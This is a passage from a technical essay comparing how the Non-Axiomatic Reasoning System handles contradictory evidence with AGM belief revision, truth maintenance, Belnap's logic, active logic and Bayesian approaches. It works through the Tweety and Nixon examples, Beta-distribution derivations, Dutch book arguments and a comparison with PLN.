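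In the benchmark, "False" means that the premises contradict the claim. The benchmark has no answer for premises that contradict one another, and its thresholds would hide such a conflict. Two equally strong, opposite reports merge to a frequency of 0.50, which counts as "True". The merged belief about Tweety, at 0.21, counts as "Uncertain", even though most of the evidence is against it.

Some problems may contain accidental contradictions, because the translation program turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", which together make a stronger claim. Suppose a problem states that everyone at work is in the office or the workshop, and that Ana is at work but not in the office. These premises are consistent, but their translation implies both that Ana is in the office and that she is not. Learning how ONA handles such cases would take a separate study, because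 the benchmark's creators kept only problems that ONA answered correctly.

The earlier experiments by Hammer and Lofthouse tested other abilities. In one, ONA answered questions about drawings, such as what is to the left of an unfilled circle, and was right 80 percent of the time within 50 inference steps.

*Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) comes closest to testing how the system handles conflicting evidence. Using methods adapted from research on animal learning, it had ONA learn by trial and error which of several stimuli to choose. ONA reached perfect accuracy on the simplest task. In another task, the conditions changed midway, so ONA had to change its choices. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a 2026 review of this work, calls this task reversal learning and reports that trials came in blocks of six, with a reward for every correct response.

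Reversal learning gives the system evidence for and against the same rule, but at different times, and only the later evidence still applies. Simple pooling works badly here because old evidence counts as much as new. With k = 1, ten successes give a rule an expectation of 0.95, and it takes ten failures of equal weight to bring that back to 0.5. After 100 successes, it takes 100 failures. Hammer and Lofthouse see an advantage in letting the amount of evidence determine how fast ONA learns, because the designer has no learning rate to tune. When the environment changes, however, the same property makes the system slow to abandon a well-tested rule.

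A harder test would have a person contradict something ONA had learned on its own. In one example from *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, ONA learned a rule from a single rewarded trial. The rule had a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.19, equivalent to about 0.23 units of evidence. If a user then denied the rule at ⟨0, 0.9⟩, that denial would count as much as about 38 such trials.

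## How other logics handle the same contradiction

NARS dealt with Tweety, the bird that does not fly, by compromise. It merged an observer's report with its own deduction from the rule that birds fly, and gave "Tweety flies" a frequency of about 0.21. Other researchers have designed systems that start from the same three statements and end up with different beliefs:

1. Birds fly.
2. Tweety is a bird.
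3. Tweety does not fly.

The statements contradict each other only if the first means that all birds fly. If it means that birds normally fly, Tweety can be an exception. But a system that has already concluded that Tweety flies must still withdraw that conclusion.

### Belief revision

The best-known theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. A reasoner in this model either believes a statement or does not, without degrees. It also believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The model has three operations:

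- *Expansion* adds a statement, along with whatever follows from it and the old beliefs.
- *Contraction* gives up a statement without adding another.
- *Revision* adds a statement and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

Revision combines the other two. If K is the set of beliefs and φ is the new statement, then

K ∗ φ = (K − ¬φ) + φ

In the example, the reasoner first gives up "Tweety flies" and then adds "Tweety does not fly".

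Deleting "Tweety flies" is not enough, because the first two statements still entail it. Carnielli and Testa, in *Paraconsistent Logics for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe a standard solution called partial meet contraction. The reasoner finds the largest subsets of its beliefs that do not entail "Tweety flies", selects the ones it values most, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. For simplicity, suppose the rule concerns only Tweety: "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". Then there are exactly two such subsets and three possible selections (either subset alone, or both).

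| Subsets selected | What remains after contraction | Beliefs after adding the report |
|---|---|---|
| The one containing "Tweety is a bird" | Tweety is a bird | Tweety is a bird that does not fly, and the rule is false |
| The one containing the rule | Tweety is a bird if and only if Tweety flies | Tweety does not fly, so Tweety is not a bird |
| Both | If Tweety flies, Tweety is a bird | Tweety does not fly, and may or may not be a bird |

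Logic permits all three outcomes. To choose among them, the reasoner needs to order its beliefs by *entrenchment*, which Strass (2025), in *Inconsistency Handling*, describes as a belief's resistance to change. Any belief more entrenched than "Tweety flies" survives the contraction. A reasoner that ranks "Tweety is a bird" above "Tweety flies" gets the outcome in the first row. One that ranks the rule above "Tweety flies" gets the outcome in the second row and decides that Tweety is some other animal, which would be correct if the observer had misidentified it.

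The ordering has to satisfy five conditions, one of which is that a weaker claim must be at least as entrenched as any stronger claim that entails it. "All birds except Tweety fly" is therefore at least as entrenched as "all birds fly", and a reasoner can give up the second while keeping the first. A theorem establishes that every ordering that meets the five conditions produces a contraction that meets the theory's general requirements, and that every contraction that meets those requirements comes from such an ordering.

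The main drawback comes from the assumption that the reasoner believes everything its beliefs entail. No finite machine can do this, since every belief has infinitely many consequences. Perlis (1994), in *Logic for a Lifetime*, points out that such a reasoner would already believe Fermat's Last Theorem. Gogoladze adds that the reasoner would notice every contradiction immediately, so the theory does not cover a person who has not yet noticed one.

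Under the same assumption, a reasoner that believes all birds fly also believes "if Tweety flies, then all birds fly", because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its second part is true. The AGM requirements for contraction make the reasoner keep this conditional when it gives up "Tweety flies". If it later learned that Tweety does fly, it would go back to believing that all birds fly, on the evidence of one bird. Some later theories drop the requirement that causes this, which is called *recovery*.

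AGM revision also always accepts the new statement. If the observer is wrong, the reasoner believes the mistake completely until another report corrects it.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, records the reasons for each belief. It works alongside a reasoning program that supplies the statements and the inferences. The system labels each statement *in* if the program currently believes it and *out* otherwise. A justification for a statement lists other statements that must be in and, for a default, statements that must be out. Tweety's case could go as follows:

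1. A user enters "Tweety is a bird", and the system labels it in.
2. The reasoning program adds a justification for "Tweety flies", which requires "Tweety is a bird" to be in and "Tweety is abnormal" to be out. Nothing yet supports "Tweety is abnormal", so "Tweety flies" is in.
3. The observer reports that Tweety does not fly, and the reasoning program declares a contradiction.
4. The system follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind the contradiction, meaning beliefs that are in only because something else is out. The only one is "Tweety flies".
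5. The system uses the contradiction as a justification for "Tweety is abnormal". That statement is now in, so "Tweety flies" goes out, along with everything that depended on it, such as "Tweety will escape if the cage is open".

The program now believes that Tweety is an abnormal bird that does not fly, but it still expects the next bird to fly. If the observer withdraws the report, "Tweety is abnormal" loses its justification, and the program restores "Tweety flies" without any new reasoning.

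These records take up memory, and they have to be complete. The system cannot interpret the statements it labels, so it depends on the reasoning program to declare the contradiction and on a designer to decide which beliefs count as assumptions. If the contradiction had rested on two assumptions, the system would have had to choose one to reject, and the records would not have shown which was false.

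Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 avoids this choice by keeping several consistent contexts at once. Suppose its assumptions are that birds fly (R), that Tweety is a bird (B) and that the observer is right (O). The system notes that "Tweety flies" depends on R and B, and that "Tweety does not fly" depends on O. It then rules out only the combination of all three. This leaves three largest contexts:

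- {R, B}, in which Tweety flies.
- {R, O}, in which Tweety does not fly and may not be a bird.
- {B, O}, in which Tweety is a bird that does not fly.

An engineer looking for a fault in a circuit may want a list of the explanations that remain possible, but a robot that has to decide whether to shut Tweety's cage needs a further rule. Strass describes a sceptical rule, which accepts only what follows in every largest context, and a credulous rule, which accepts what follows in at least one. The sceptical rule gives no answer about whether Tweety flies, and the credulous rule gives both answers.

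The number of possible contexts doubles with each added assumption. Three assumptions give eight contexts and 20 give more than a million, although the system does not have to store each one separately.

### Belnap's four values

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Nuel Belnap designed a well-known example in the 1970s for a computer that receives information from several sources. The computer marks a statement "told true" when a source asserts it and "told false" when a source denies it. A statement can have either mark, both or neither, which gives four values.

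| Reports received | Value | Answer to "Does Tweety fly?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | Don't know |
| Tweety flies | True | Yes |
| Tweety does not fly | False | No |
| Both | Both | Yes and no |

The values "neither" and "both" distinguish ignorance from conflict. A database that stored "unknown" for either one would lose this distinction. NARS also preserves it, by storing confidence as well as frequency.

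In Belnap's logic, the rule that birds fly marks "Tweety flies" as "told true" and the observer marks it as "told false", so its value is "both". "Tweety is a bird" stays true, and nothing follows about the moon. The last step of the classical proof takes "Tweety flies or the moon is made of cheese", rules out "Tweety flies" because Tweety does not fly, and concludes that the moon is made of cheese. This step fails in Belnap's logic because a statement that is told false can also be told true, so denying "Tweety flies" does not rule it out.

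Giving up this step also blocks some ordinary reasoning. Classical logic treats "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" as equivalent to "Tweety is not a bird, or Tweety flies". To conclude "Tweety flies" from the second form, a reasoner must use the same step to rule out "Tweety is not a bird", so a four-valued reasoner that read the rule this way could not apply it. Belnap instead treated a rule as an instruction to update the database. In this example, the instruction is to mark "Tweety flies" as told true whenever "Tweety is a bird" is told true.

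Another solution is to mark the statements that are safe to reason about classically. Carnielli and Testa describe the logics of formal inconsistency, which do this with a symbol meaning "this statement is consistent". A contradiction leads to explosion only if the statement involved carries that symbol. If "Tweety is a bird" carries it and "Tweety flies" does not, the reasoner can apply the rule to Tweety as usual, and the conflict about flying does not lead to explosion. The designer or the reasoner has to decide which statements should carry the symbol, and that decision can be wrong.

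Belnap's logic only adds marks, so a statement that has the value "both" keeps it however many sources later confirm the statement. Strass gives the example of a database that has received reports both that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 and that he did not. Even an official result would not change the entry from "both".

Gogoladze objects to paraconsistent logics in general because they allow that believing a contradiction can be rational, and so give no reason to repair it. The objection fits Belnap's database fairly well but seems too broad. Allard Tamminga's 2001 system allows contradictory information but requires the beliefs it extracts from that information to be consistent. Others have defined paraconsistent versions of AGM revision, including one in which the reasoner adds the new statement first, tolerates the contradiction for a while, and then gives up the old belief.

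### Active logic

Perlis thinks that alternating between reasoning and repair, as in truth maintenance, is a mistake because deciding what to believe is itself reasoning. In one of his examples, he hears a television meteorologist report that the temperature fell to one degree below zero, and he believes the report without any apparent inference. In the other, his four-year-old son tells him that Bill Clinton is six feet eight inches tall. Perlis does not believe him, because the boy often exaggerates and the news would have mentioned a president that tall. A system that paused its reasoning while it updated its beliefs could not use what it knew about the boy and the news to assess the boy's claim.

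Active logic, which Perlis developed with Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and others, keeps reasoning throughout. It treats inference as a process in time. At each step, the reasoner applies its rules once to the beliefs from the previous step, so it never has to believe all the consequences of its beliefs. In a simple version, Tweety's case takes five steps.

| Step | What the reasoner believes |
|---|---|
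| 1 | Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird |
| 2 | It adds "Tweety flies" |
| 3 | The report arrives, so it believes both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" |
| 4 | It notices that its beliefs at step 3 contained a contradiction |
| 5 | It no longer trusts either statement, but keeps the record of the contradiction |

At step 5, the reasoner still believes that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, so it could derive "Tweety flies" again. Perlis's advice covers this case because the reasoner also stops trusting beliefs closely related to the two that conflict. It can then use its other knowledge, such as that the observer was standing next to the cage, to decide which beliefs to reinstate.

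Old beliefs remain useful even after the reasoner stops trusting them. In another of Perlis's examples, someone who remembers the wrong combination for a lock can try variations on it, such as reversing the numbers, instead of starting from nothing.

Active logic is better than AGM at handling a reasoner that has not yet noticed a contradiction, but it guarantees less about the result. Perlis expects that resolving a conflict will depend heavily on the subject and require existing expertise, help from an expert, or trial and error. The logic provides a way to notice the conflict and limit the damage. Until the reasoner finds the relevant knowledge, it may hold no belief about whether Tweety flies, even if the report was excellent.

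### Comparison with NARS

| | Does it remove one side? | Does the amount of evidence matter? | Can it revise the rule that birds fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Yes, always the old belief | Only if it affects the entrenchment ordering | Yes, by giving it up |
| Doyle's truth maintenance | Yes, but it keeps the record | No | Only if the designer records the rule as an assumption |
| De Kleer's contexts | No, it separates them | No | It can drop the rule in some contexts |
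| Belnap's four values | No, it keeps both | No | It can mark the rule as disputed, if the rule is stored as a statement |
| Active logic | It stops trusting both, at least for a time | Only through other knowledge | Yes, if it decides that the rule is at fault |
| NARS | No, it merges them | Yes | Yes, by degrees |

Entrenchment in the AGM model is the closest counterpart to confidence in NARS, since both determine how strongly a belief resists change. Confidence always reflects the amount of evidence, but the AGM model does not specify where an entrenchment ordering comes from. It could be based on evidence, the usefulness of each belief, or a designer's preferences. The original model also does not specify how the ordering should change after a revision, so a reasoner may lack the ordering it needs for the next one.

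Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, so one rule implies that he was a pacifist and another implies that he was not. Many non-monotonic logics either reach no conclusion or offer two incompatible ones. NARS counts evidence, so it can merge the two deductions into one conclusion that depends on the evidence for each rule, as *Rigid Flexibility* explains. Suppose both rules have a frequency of 1, with a confidence of 0.9 for the rule about Quakers and 0.8 for the rule about Republicans, and the system believes both facts about Nixon with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. "Nixon is a pacifist" then gets a frequency of about 0.62. If the two rules had equal support, it would get 0.5.

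The amount of evidence also matters when one rule is more specific than another. Logics of this kind usually prefer the specific rule, so "penguins do not fly" overrides "birds fly". Wang gives an example in which the specific rule rests on very little evidence. Someone has to predict whether John Smith, a male white-collar worker, will live to 40, and has files on 1,000 men who did and on one male white-collar worker who died at 35. Wang thinks hardly anyone would predict an early death from that single case, which seems right.

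The answer from NARS is less convincing. It gives the prediction from men in general a confidence of

1/2 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 0.4995

The factor of 1/2 comes from the one property that John shares with that group, being male. He shares two properties with male white-collar workers, so the prediction from n early deaths among them has a confidence of

2/3 × n/(n + 1)

Both predictions use the fact that John is male, so NARS cannot merge them and chooses the one with higher confidence. The second prediction's confidence is 0.44 with two early deaths, so NARS predicts survival, but with three it is exactly 0.5 and NARS predicts an early death. A million men who reached 40 would make no difference, because the first prediction's confidence can never reach 0.5. NARS takes sample size into account here, but the number of shared properties limits how much a large sample can count.

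### Can non-monotonic logics revise their defaults?

Wang mainly criticizes non-monotonic logics for revising conclusions but not the defaults that produced them. In his dissertation, he describes their defaults as "usually unchangeable". He goes further in *Rigid Flexibility*, arguing that, in NARS terms, every default has a confidence of 1 and no new evidence can revise it.

The criticism is accurate for default logic as Raymond Reiter presented it in 1980. His version of the rule lets a reasoner conclude that a bird flies as long as this is consistent with what it believes. The report about Tweety blocks the conclusion for Tweety but doesn't change the rule. After 1,000 flightless birds, the reasoner would still expect the next bird to fly. NARS, by contrast, lowers the frequency of "birds fly" slightly after Tweety alone.

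Some systems that use defaults can also change them. In Bhushan's *Preferential Ordering of Beliefs for Default Reasoning*, a contradiction leads the system to revise some of the propositions that produced it, which could include a general rule. An AGM reasoner can give up "all birds fly" in the same way as any other belief that is not a logical truth. Neither method needs a number attached to the rule, but without one the reasoner can only keep the rule or drop it, not trust it less.

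Programs can also learn defaults from examples. FOLD, an algorithm that Farhad Shakerin, Elmer Salazar and Gopal Gupta published in 2017, can learn from a list of flying and flightless animals that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal. It learns different rules from a different list, so evidence can change a default, including evidence about how many cases the rule covers.

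The claim in *Rigid Flexibility* is therefore about right for the inference rules of default logic itself, but too strong if it covers every system that reasons with defaults. Wang (2021) makes the claim more carefully in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, placing default logic and AGM revision among extensions of classical reasoning whose conclusions are only as reliable as the knowledge they start from. FOLD fits this description because it learns a rule before the logic uses it. NARS learns and uses the rule in the same process, so each exception the system considers can affect the rule immediately. This may be a small advantage for a program that can stop and relearn its rules every night, but it matters more for a robot that encounters a new exception in the middle of a task.

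### What NARS gives up

An AGM reasoner is guaranteed to accept each new statement, to have consistent beliefs afterward unless the statement contradicts itself, and to keep all its old beliefs if none conflict with the statement. Logically equivalent statements are also guaranteed to have the same effect. NARS guarantees none of these. It gives the observer's report only partial influence, and its beliefs may still conflict after revision. Its answer can also depend on how a report is worded and on which beliefs it had combined before the user asked.

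One advantage of NARS is that pooling evidence gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in, provided the system eventually pools all of them. An AGM reasoner given "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly", by contrast, believes whichever it received last.

The AGM guarantees also concern how new beliefs relate to old ones, not whether either set is true. They apply in full only to a reasoner that believes all the consequences of its beliefs. Perlis reports that defenders of models of such reasoners compare them to the ideal gas laws, which describe real gases well enough to be useful. He doubts the comparison, since an ideal reasoner never has to notice a contradiction or decide what to do while it is still confused. In a small, closed domain, however, a program can sometimes work out everything that matters. For instance, a program that checks whether the parts of a lift are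 compatible might meet the AGM requirements exactly, and its users would then have little reason to prefer NARS. Wang himself usually prefers a conventional method when it can guarantee a correct solution.

In practice, the most important loss may be the ability to retract a report. Suppose the observer admits to having watched the wrong bird. Doyle's system withdraws the report and everything that depended on it, and "Tweety flies" returns to its earlier status. NARS cannot subtract the report from a merged belief. Wang explains that this would require a record of exactly how much each input contributed, and NARS keeps only a limited list of inputs. A user could enter the opposite report at the same confidence, but this would raise the frequency of "Tweety flies" from 0.21 to only about 0.55, compared with 0.90 before the mistaken report. OpenNARS may still have the original belief in memory,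 but it would answer the user with the merged one, which has higher confidence.

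## The dispute over probability theory

Most of the logics that handled Tweety without numbers did not record how much evidence they had. Probability theory is the standard way to reason with degrees of belief, but Wang first argued in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) that a probability does not record the amount of evidence either. He restated the argument in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004). *Formalization of Evidence* (Wang, 2011) argues that each belief needs at least two numbers in a system open to new evidence.

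He argues against the Bayesian approach, by which he means a system that represents what it knows as a probability distribution over a set of propositions and learns by *conditioning*, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the new fact. Suppose the system gives "it is windy" a probability of 0.4 and "it is windy and raining" a probability of 0.3. When it learns that it is windy, its probability of rain becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

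### Wang's argument

The 1993 argument has six steps:

1. Every starting distribution depends on background knowledge, such as statistics, somebody's estimates, or a rule for treating unknown options as equally likely.
2. A system can condition on a piece of news only if the news is plainly true or false, concerns a proposition already in the system's set, and had a probability above 0.
3. Background knowledge does not have to meet these requirements.
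4. A designer can therefore build in knowledge at the start that the system could never learn later by conditioning.
5. To merge its probability for a statement with a conflicting one from another source, the system needs to know what evidence lies behind each number.
6. A distribution does not contain this information, because different background knowledge can produce the same distribution.

Wang concludes that a Bayesian system cannot, in general, revise its background knowledge. If new knowledge conflicts with that background, the system can only replace the old knowledge with the new.

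He illustrates the third step with a system whose propositions include "birds can fly" but don't mention Tweety, a flightless bird. A designer who knows of Tweety can take it into account when setting the starting probabilities. If the system learns of Tweety only after it has started running, it cannot condition on the discovery, because none of its propositions is about Tweety.

Bayesians can easily deal with one of the requirements. A probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives, so they usually advise against giving it to anything that could conceivably be true. The requirement that the proposition already be in the set is harder to avoid. Two yes-or-no questions, for instance, have four possible combinations of answers. Each new certainty must rule out at least one combination, so after at most three new certainties the system has nothing left to learn. A designer can supply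 a far larger set, but has to choose it before anyone knows what the system will encounter.

Richard Jeffrey's rule relaxes the requirement that news be plainly true or false. If some experience changes the probability of A to m, the rule gives every other proposition x the new probability

P′(x) = P(x given A) × m + P(x given not A) × (1 − m)

Wang objects that the new value for A completely replaces the old one. If the system assigned 0.9 to "Tweety flies" and a new report gives 0.1, the result is 0.1, whether the 0.9 came from one sighting or a thousand. He calls this updating, as opposed to revision, in which old and new evidence both count.

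He says the same of one of Judea Pearl's methods, in which the user enters a likelihood ratio for uncertain evidence, but he seems to be wrong here. Suppose a witness reports that Tweety cannot fly, and that such a report is nine times as likely if Tweety cannot fly as if it can. A system that gives a probability of 0.9 to Tweety flying has odds of 9 to 1 in favour. The report divides those odds by nine, which leaves even odds, or a probability of 0.5, so the old opinion has counted for as much as the new report.

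The same example shows a limit of the fifth step. Whether Tweety can fly is a single fact. If witnesses make their mistakes independently, the system should go from 0.9 to 0.5 whatever mixture of earlier testimony brought it to 0.9, so one number is enough. The fifth step is much stronger for general statements such as "birds fly", where the system is estimating the share of birds that fly.

### Doves, swans and penguins

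Wang's worked example concerns a statement of this second sort. A user tells NARS about three kinds of bird, each time with a confidence of 0.9. The system generalises from each kind by induction, then pools the results. The version of NARS at the time used k = 2.

| What the user has told NARS so far | Truth-value of "bird → flyer" |
|---|---|
| Doves are birds, and 90 percent of them fly | ⟨0.9, 0.288⟩ |
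| The same about swans | ⟨0.9, 0.447⟩ |
| Penguins are birds, and none of them fly | ⟨0.6, 0.548⟩ |

The swans double the evidence without changing the frequency, but they limit how far the penguins later lower it. Without the swans, the penguins would have lowered the frequency to 0.45 instead of 0.6. A system that had stored only "0.9" could not determine which result was right.

### Keeping a distribution over the unknown rate

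Bayesians can reply that a competent Bayesian would never store only 0.9. Suppose one person has never seen a certain coin tossed and considers every bias equally likely, while another started out the same way and has since seen 99 heads and 99 tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5. If both then see a head, the first person's probability rises to 0.667 and the second's to only 0.502. Their distributions over *sequences* of tosses therefore differ, and the difference reflects how much evidence each has. The sixth step therefore fails for any kind of evidence that the distribution already covers.

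Pearl proposed measuring confidence in roughly this way, by how widely a belief would vary across the possible findings. Wang agrees that ignorance depends on how far future evidence could move a belief, but he objects that Pearl counts only findings the system can condition on, so the measure misses ignorance about the background knowledge itself. This seems right, but the objection is narrower than the one about a single number. It concerns surprises that nobody provided for, as in the Tweety example.

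Another of Wang's replies is less successful. Peter Cheeseman had suggested that a standard deviation could capture how much an expectation might change. Wang answers that if n tests all give the same result, the standard deviation of the results is 0 whatever n is. That is true, but the standard deviation of a distribution over the unknown success rate does shrink as n grows. If all rates are considered equally likely at first, it is about 0.24 after one success and 0.01 after 100 successes in a row.

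Some reasoning systems also implement this reply. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) represents an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, where earlier probabilistic logic programs used an exact number. It defines how to add, multiply and divide these distributions, and approximates each result with another beta distribution.

### Deriving NAL's numbers from a Beta prior

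That family, the Beta distributions, leads directly to NAL's formulas. Beta(a, b) gives each possible rate p, from 0 to 1, a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). Suppose a Bayesian starts with Beta(k/2, k/2), which is symmetrical around 0.5, and then observes w+ successes and w− failures. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that sequence is p^(w+) × (1 − p)^(w−). Multiplying the starting weight by this adds w+ to the first exponent and w− to the second, so the new distribution is Beta(w+ + k/2, w− + k/2). Since w = w+ + w−, its mean is

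(w+ + k/2)/(w + k)

NAL defines expectation as e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. This equals (w+ + k/2)/(w + k), because cf equals w+/(w + k) and 0.5(1 − c) equals (k/2)/(w + k). When k = 2, it becomes (w+ + 1)/(w + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for how likely an event is to happen again.

In this derivation, k is the number of imaginary trials, half of them successes, that the system adds to its real ones. Audun Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* uses a similar construction. Seven red balls and one of another colour give Beta(8, 2), whose mean of 0.8 is also NAL's expectation with k = 2. But Jøsang includes a base rate, which is one half in this example and can take other values. A doctor who knows that a disease affects one person in a hundred can start from 0.01. NAL's expectation always starts from 0.5, so NARS has to add such knowledge as further evidence or through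 inference.

The frequency interval has a counterpart too, in the theory of imprecise probability that Peter Walley developed. Walley's reasoner does not choose one prior. In the simplest case it keeps every prior of the form Beta(kt, k(1 − t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1. After the same observations, the mean for a given t is

(w+ + kt)/(w + k)

As t goes from 0 to 1, this rises from w+/(w + k) to (w+ + k)/(w + k), the two ends of NAL's interval. NAL's expectation is the value at t = 1/2.

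Wang (2001) pointed out the match himself in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, and noted that Walley's result requires a constant but unknown chance and independent observations. He adds that the two theories make the same decisions wherever both apply, which seems too strong. In Walley's theory, the lower end of the interval is the highest price at which a person is committed to buying a $1 bet, and the upper end is the lowest price at which the person is committed to selling one. With three successes in four observations and k = 1, the interval is 0.60 to 0.80. If somebody offers a bet on the next bird for 65 cents, Walley's reasoner may decline to take either side, while NARS, with an expectation of 0.70, would buy if it had to take one.

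### Where the two approaches part

Wang does not accept that confidence is a probability about a probability, even though the formulas match. He argues in the same 2001 paper that an open system cannot know whether a frequency will ever settle on a limit, so it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that the present frequency is close to a limit. He also expects a regress, because the second probability would be an estimate that needed a third. He says that first- and second-order probabilities would not let the system combine conflicting judgments.

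Beta distributions avoid the last two problems. In one of Wang's examples, one source has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four, three of them black. With k = 1, the two Betas are Beta(9.5, 1.5) and Beta(3.5, 1.5). A Bayesian adds their parameters and subtracts the shared prior once, which gives Beta(12.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.83. NARS merges the reports into ⟨6/7, 14/15⟩, which has the same expectation. Wang answers the regress by noting that a current confidence of c will become 1/(2 − c) after k more units of evidence, so NAL needs no third number. The parameters of a Beta determine its future confidence in the same way.

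His point about limits is better. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a Bayesian need not believe in any objective rate, only that the order of the observations is irrelevant, however long the sequence. But anyone who believes this must also believe, with probability 1, that the frequency will eventually settle down, and NAL does not assume that it will.

This affects the meaning of the numbers more than the system's behavior. Pooling also ignores order, so NARS predicts as if the rate were constant, as a Bayesian with the matching prior would. Both are slow to give up a well-tested rule when conditions change, but the Bayesian could switch to a model in which the rate can change and recent failures count for more.

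The two approaches also count different things. For "bird → flyer" at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩, one of the three positive units of evidence was a shared property, being a moving thing. A property is not a trial with a random outcome, so if we count only instances, there are two successes in three trials, and the Bayesian mean falls from 0.70 to 0.625. The Beta reading therefore fully explains NAL's arithmetic only when all the evidence comes from instances.

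The largest difference is that a Bayesian system has one joint distribution over all its propositions, which fixes the probability of every combination, while NAL has no such distribution. Wang compares each NAL statement to a separate distribution with its own background knowledge, and inference to calculation across many distributions. New evidence about one statement then changes another only if the system carries out the inference that connects them. This lets NARS accept new terms, but it can also leave the system's expectations inconsistent with one another.

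### The Dutch book argument

The usual argument for coherence rests on *Dutch books*, sets of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51, and so is willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one of them will pay, so the person loses two cents either way.

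The general form of the argument is meant to show that degrees of belief should satisfy the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these axioms: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and if two statements are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Wang accepts part of this. In the 2001 paper he treats expectation as the rate at which the system would bet if it had to choose between a statement and its negation, and he requires the two expectations to add up to 1 so that nobody can make a Dutch book against the system. NAL meets this requirement because negation swaps positive and negative evidence, so an expectation of 0.70 for "birds fly" goes with 0.30 for its negation.

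With three options, the requirement no longer protects the system. Suppose a bag holds red, green and blue balls, no ball has two colours, and someone has drawn one red ball and put it back. "Balls in this bag are red" has one unit of positive evidence, and the corresponding statements about green and blue have one unit of negative evidence each. The table shows the price each approach assigns to a $1 ticket for the next draw, with k = 1.

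| Colour | NAL's expectation | A single joint distribution | Walley's highest buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| All three | 5/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

A system that bought all three tickets at NAL's expectations would pay $1.25 and get back $1. If the bag also turned out to contain a yellow ball, the system might get back nothing. The excess over $1 shrinks as evidence builds up. After 99 draws, the three prices add up to $1.005, whatever colours were drawn.

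Wang answers this kind of objection by saying that coherence is desirable, but that a system short of knowledge and resources cannot always attain it. In the 1993 paper, he says that under some conditions nobody can guarantee that a system's beliefs do not conflict with one another. Wang and Hammer similarly argue that decision theory's assumptions about available knowledge and resources cannot hold for a general-purpose system.

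This claim is well founded for large systems. A joint distribution over 30 yes-or-no propositions covers more than a billion combinations. A Bayesian network, which records only the direct dependencies, may need 240 numbers or fewer if each proposition depends directly on at most three others. But calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The designer also has to know which dependencies to leave out.

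The bag of balls is different, because coherence there takes almost no computation. A system that knows the colours exclude one another could divide each expectation by their total. The Dutch book arises from NAL's formula, which starts every statement at 0.5 however many rivals it has, not from a shortage of time or memory. Wang's answer applies only to a system that has failed to notice a connection between its beliefs, so it does not excuse one that already knows the colours are exclusive.

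*Thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* suggests separating these cases by whether a bookmaker just as ignorant of logical consequences as the reasoner could still count on a profit. A reasoner would then have to respect only the logical relations it had already worked out. NARS could miss a distant conflict and still pass, but it would fail on the three colours once it knew they were incompatible.

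The Dutch book argument does not show that a probabilistic system would serve a designer better, either. Davis points out in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that such theorems establish only that some probabilistic model exists, and that model may not be useful for the task. The system is also sure to lose only if someone knows its prices and can trade on them. A robot that sorts balls may never meet such a person, but it could still make worse choices when it has to weigh several colours together against another option.

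### The comparison with Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues tried to keep what they valued in NARS while staying within probability theory. Their system, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), at first resembled NARS in giving each statement a *strength* (an estimated probability) and a confidence. Unlike NARS, it also gives probabilities to terms. The term probability of "cat" is the chance that something picked at random from the current context is a cat, which is higher in a household than in outer space.

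*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, December 2024) compares the two systems' formulas. It assumes that term probabilities are so uncertain that PLN can ignore them. PLN's strength for a conclusion is then the product of the premises' strengths, and its confidence is the product of their confidences. Goertzel multiplies strength by confidence, calling the result "power", and does the same with frequency and confidence in NARS. The paper works through one example each of deduction, induction and abduction. Abduction infers from a property shared by two things that one may be a kind of the other.

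The last column of this table repeats the NARS calculation with the deduction formula from Wang's specification and the usual k = 1. Goertzel used k = 0.5 and an older deduction formula, which also appears in Wang's 2001 paper.

| Rule | Premises | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's paper | NARS recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩ | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩ | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
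| Abduction | ⟨0.5, 0.7⟩ and ⟨0.4, 0.6⟩ | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

For deduction, the agreement in Goertzel's version is exact for any premises, because the older formula makes frequency times confidence equal to the product of all four numbers in the premises. He stresses that strength alone does not match. With the newer formula, the frequency is 0.42, which equals PLN's strength, but the powers differ by more than a factor of two.

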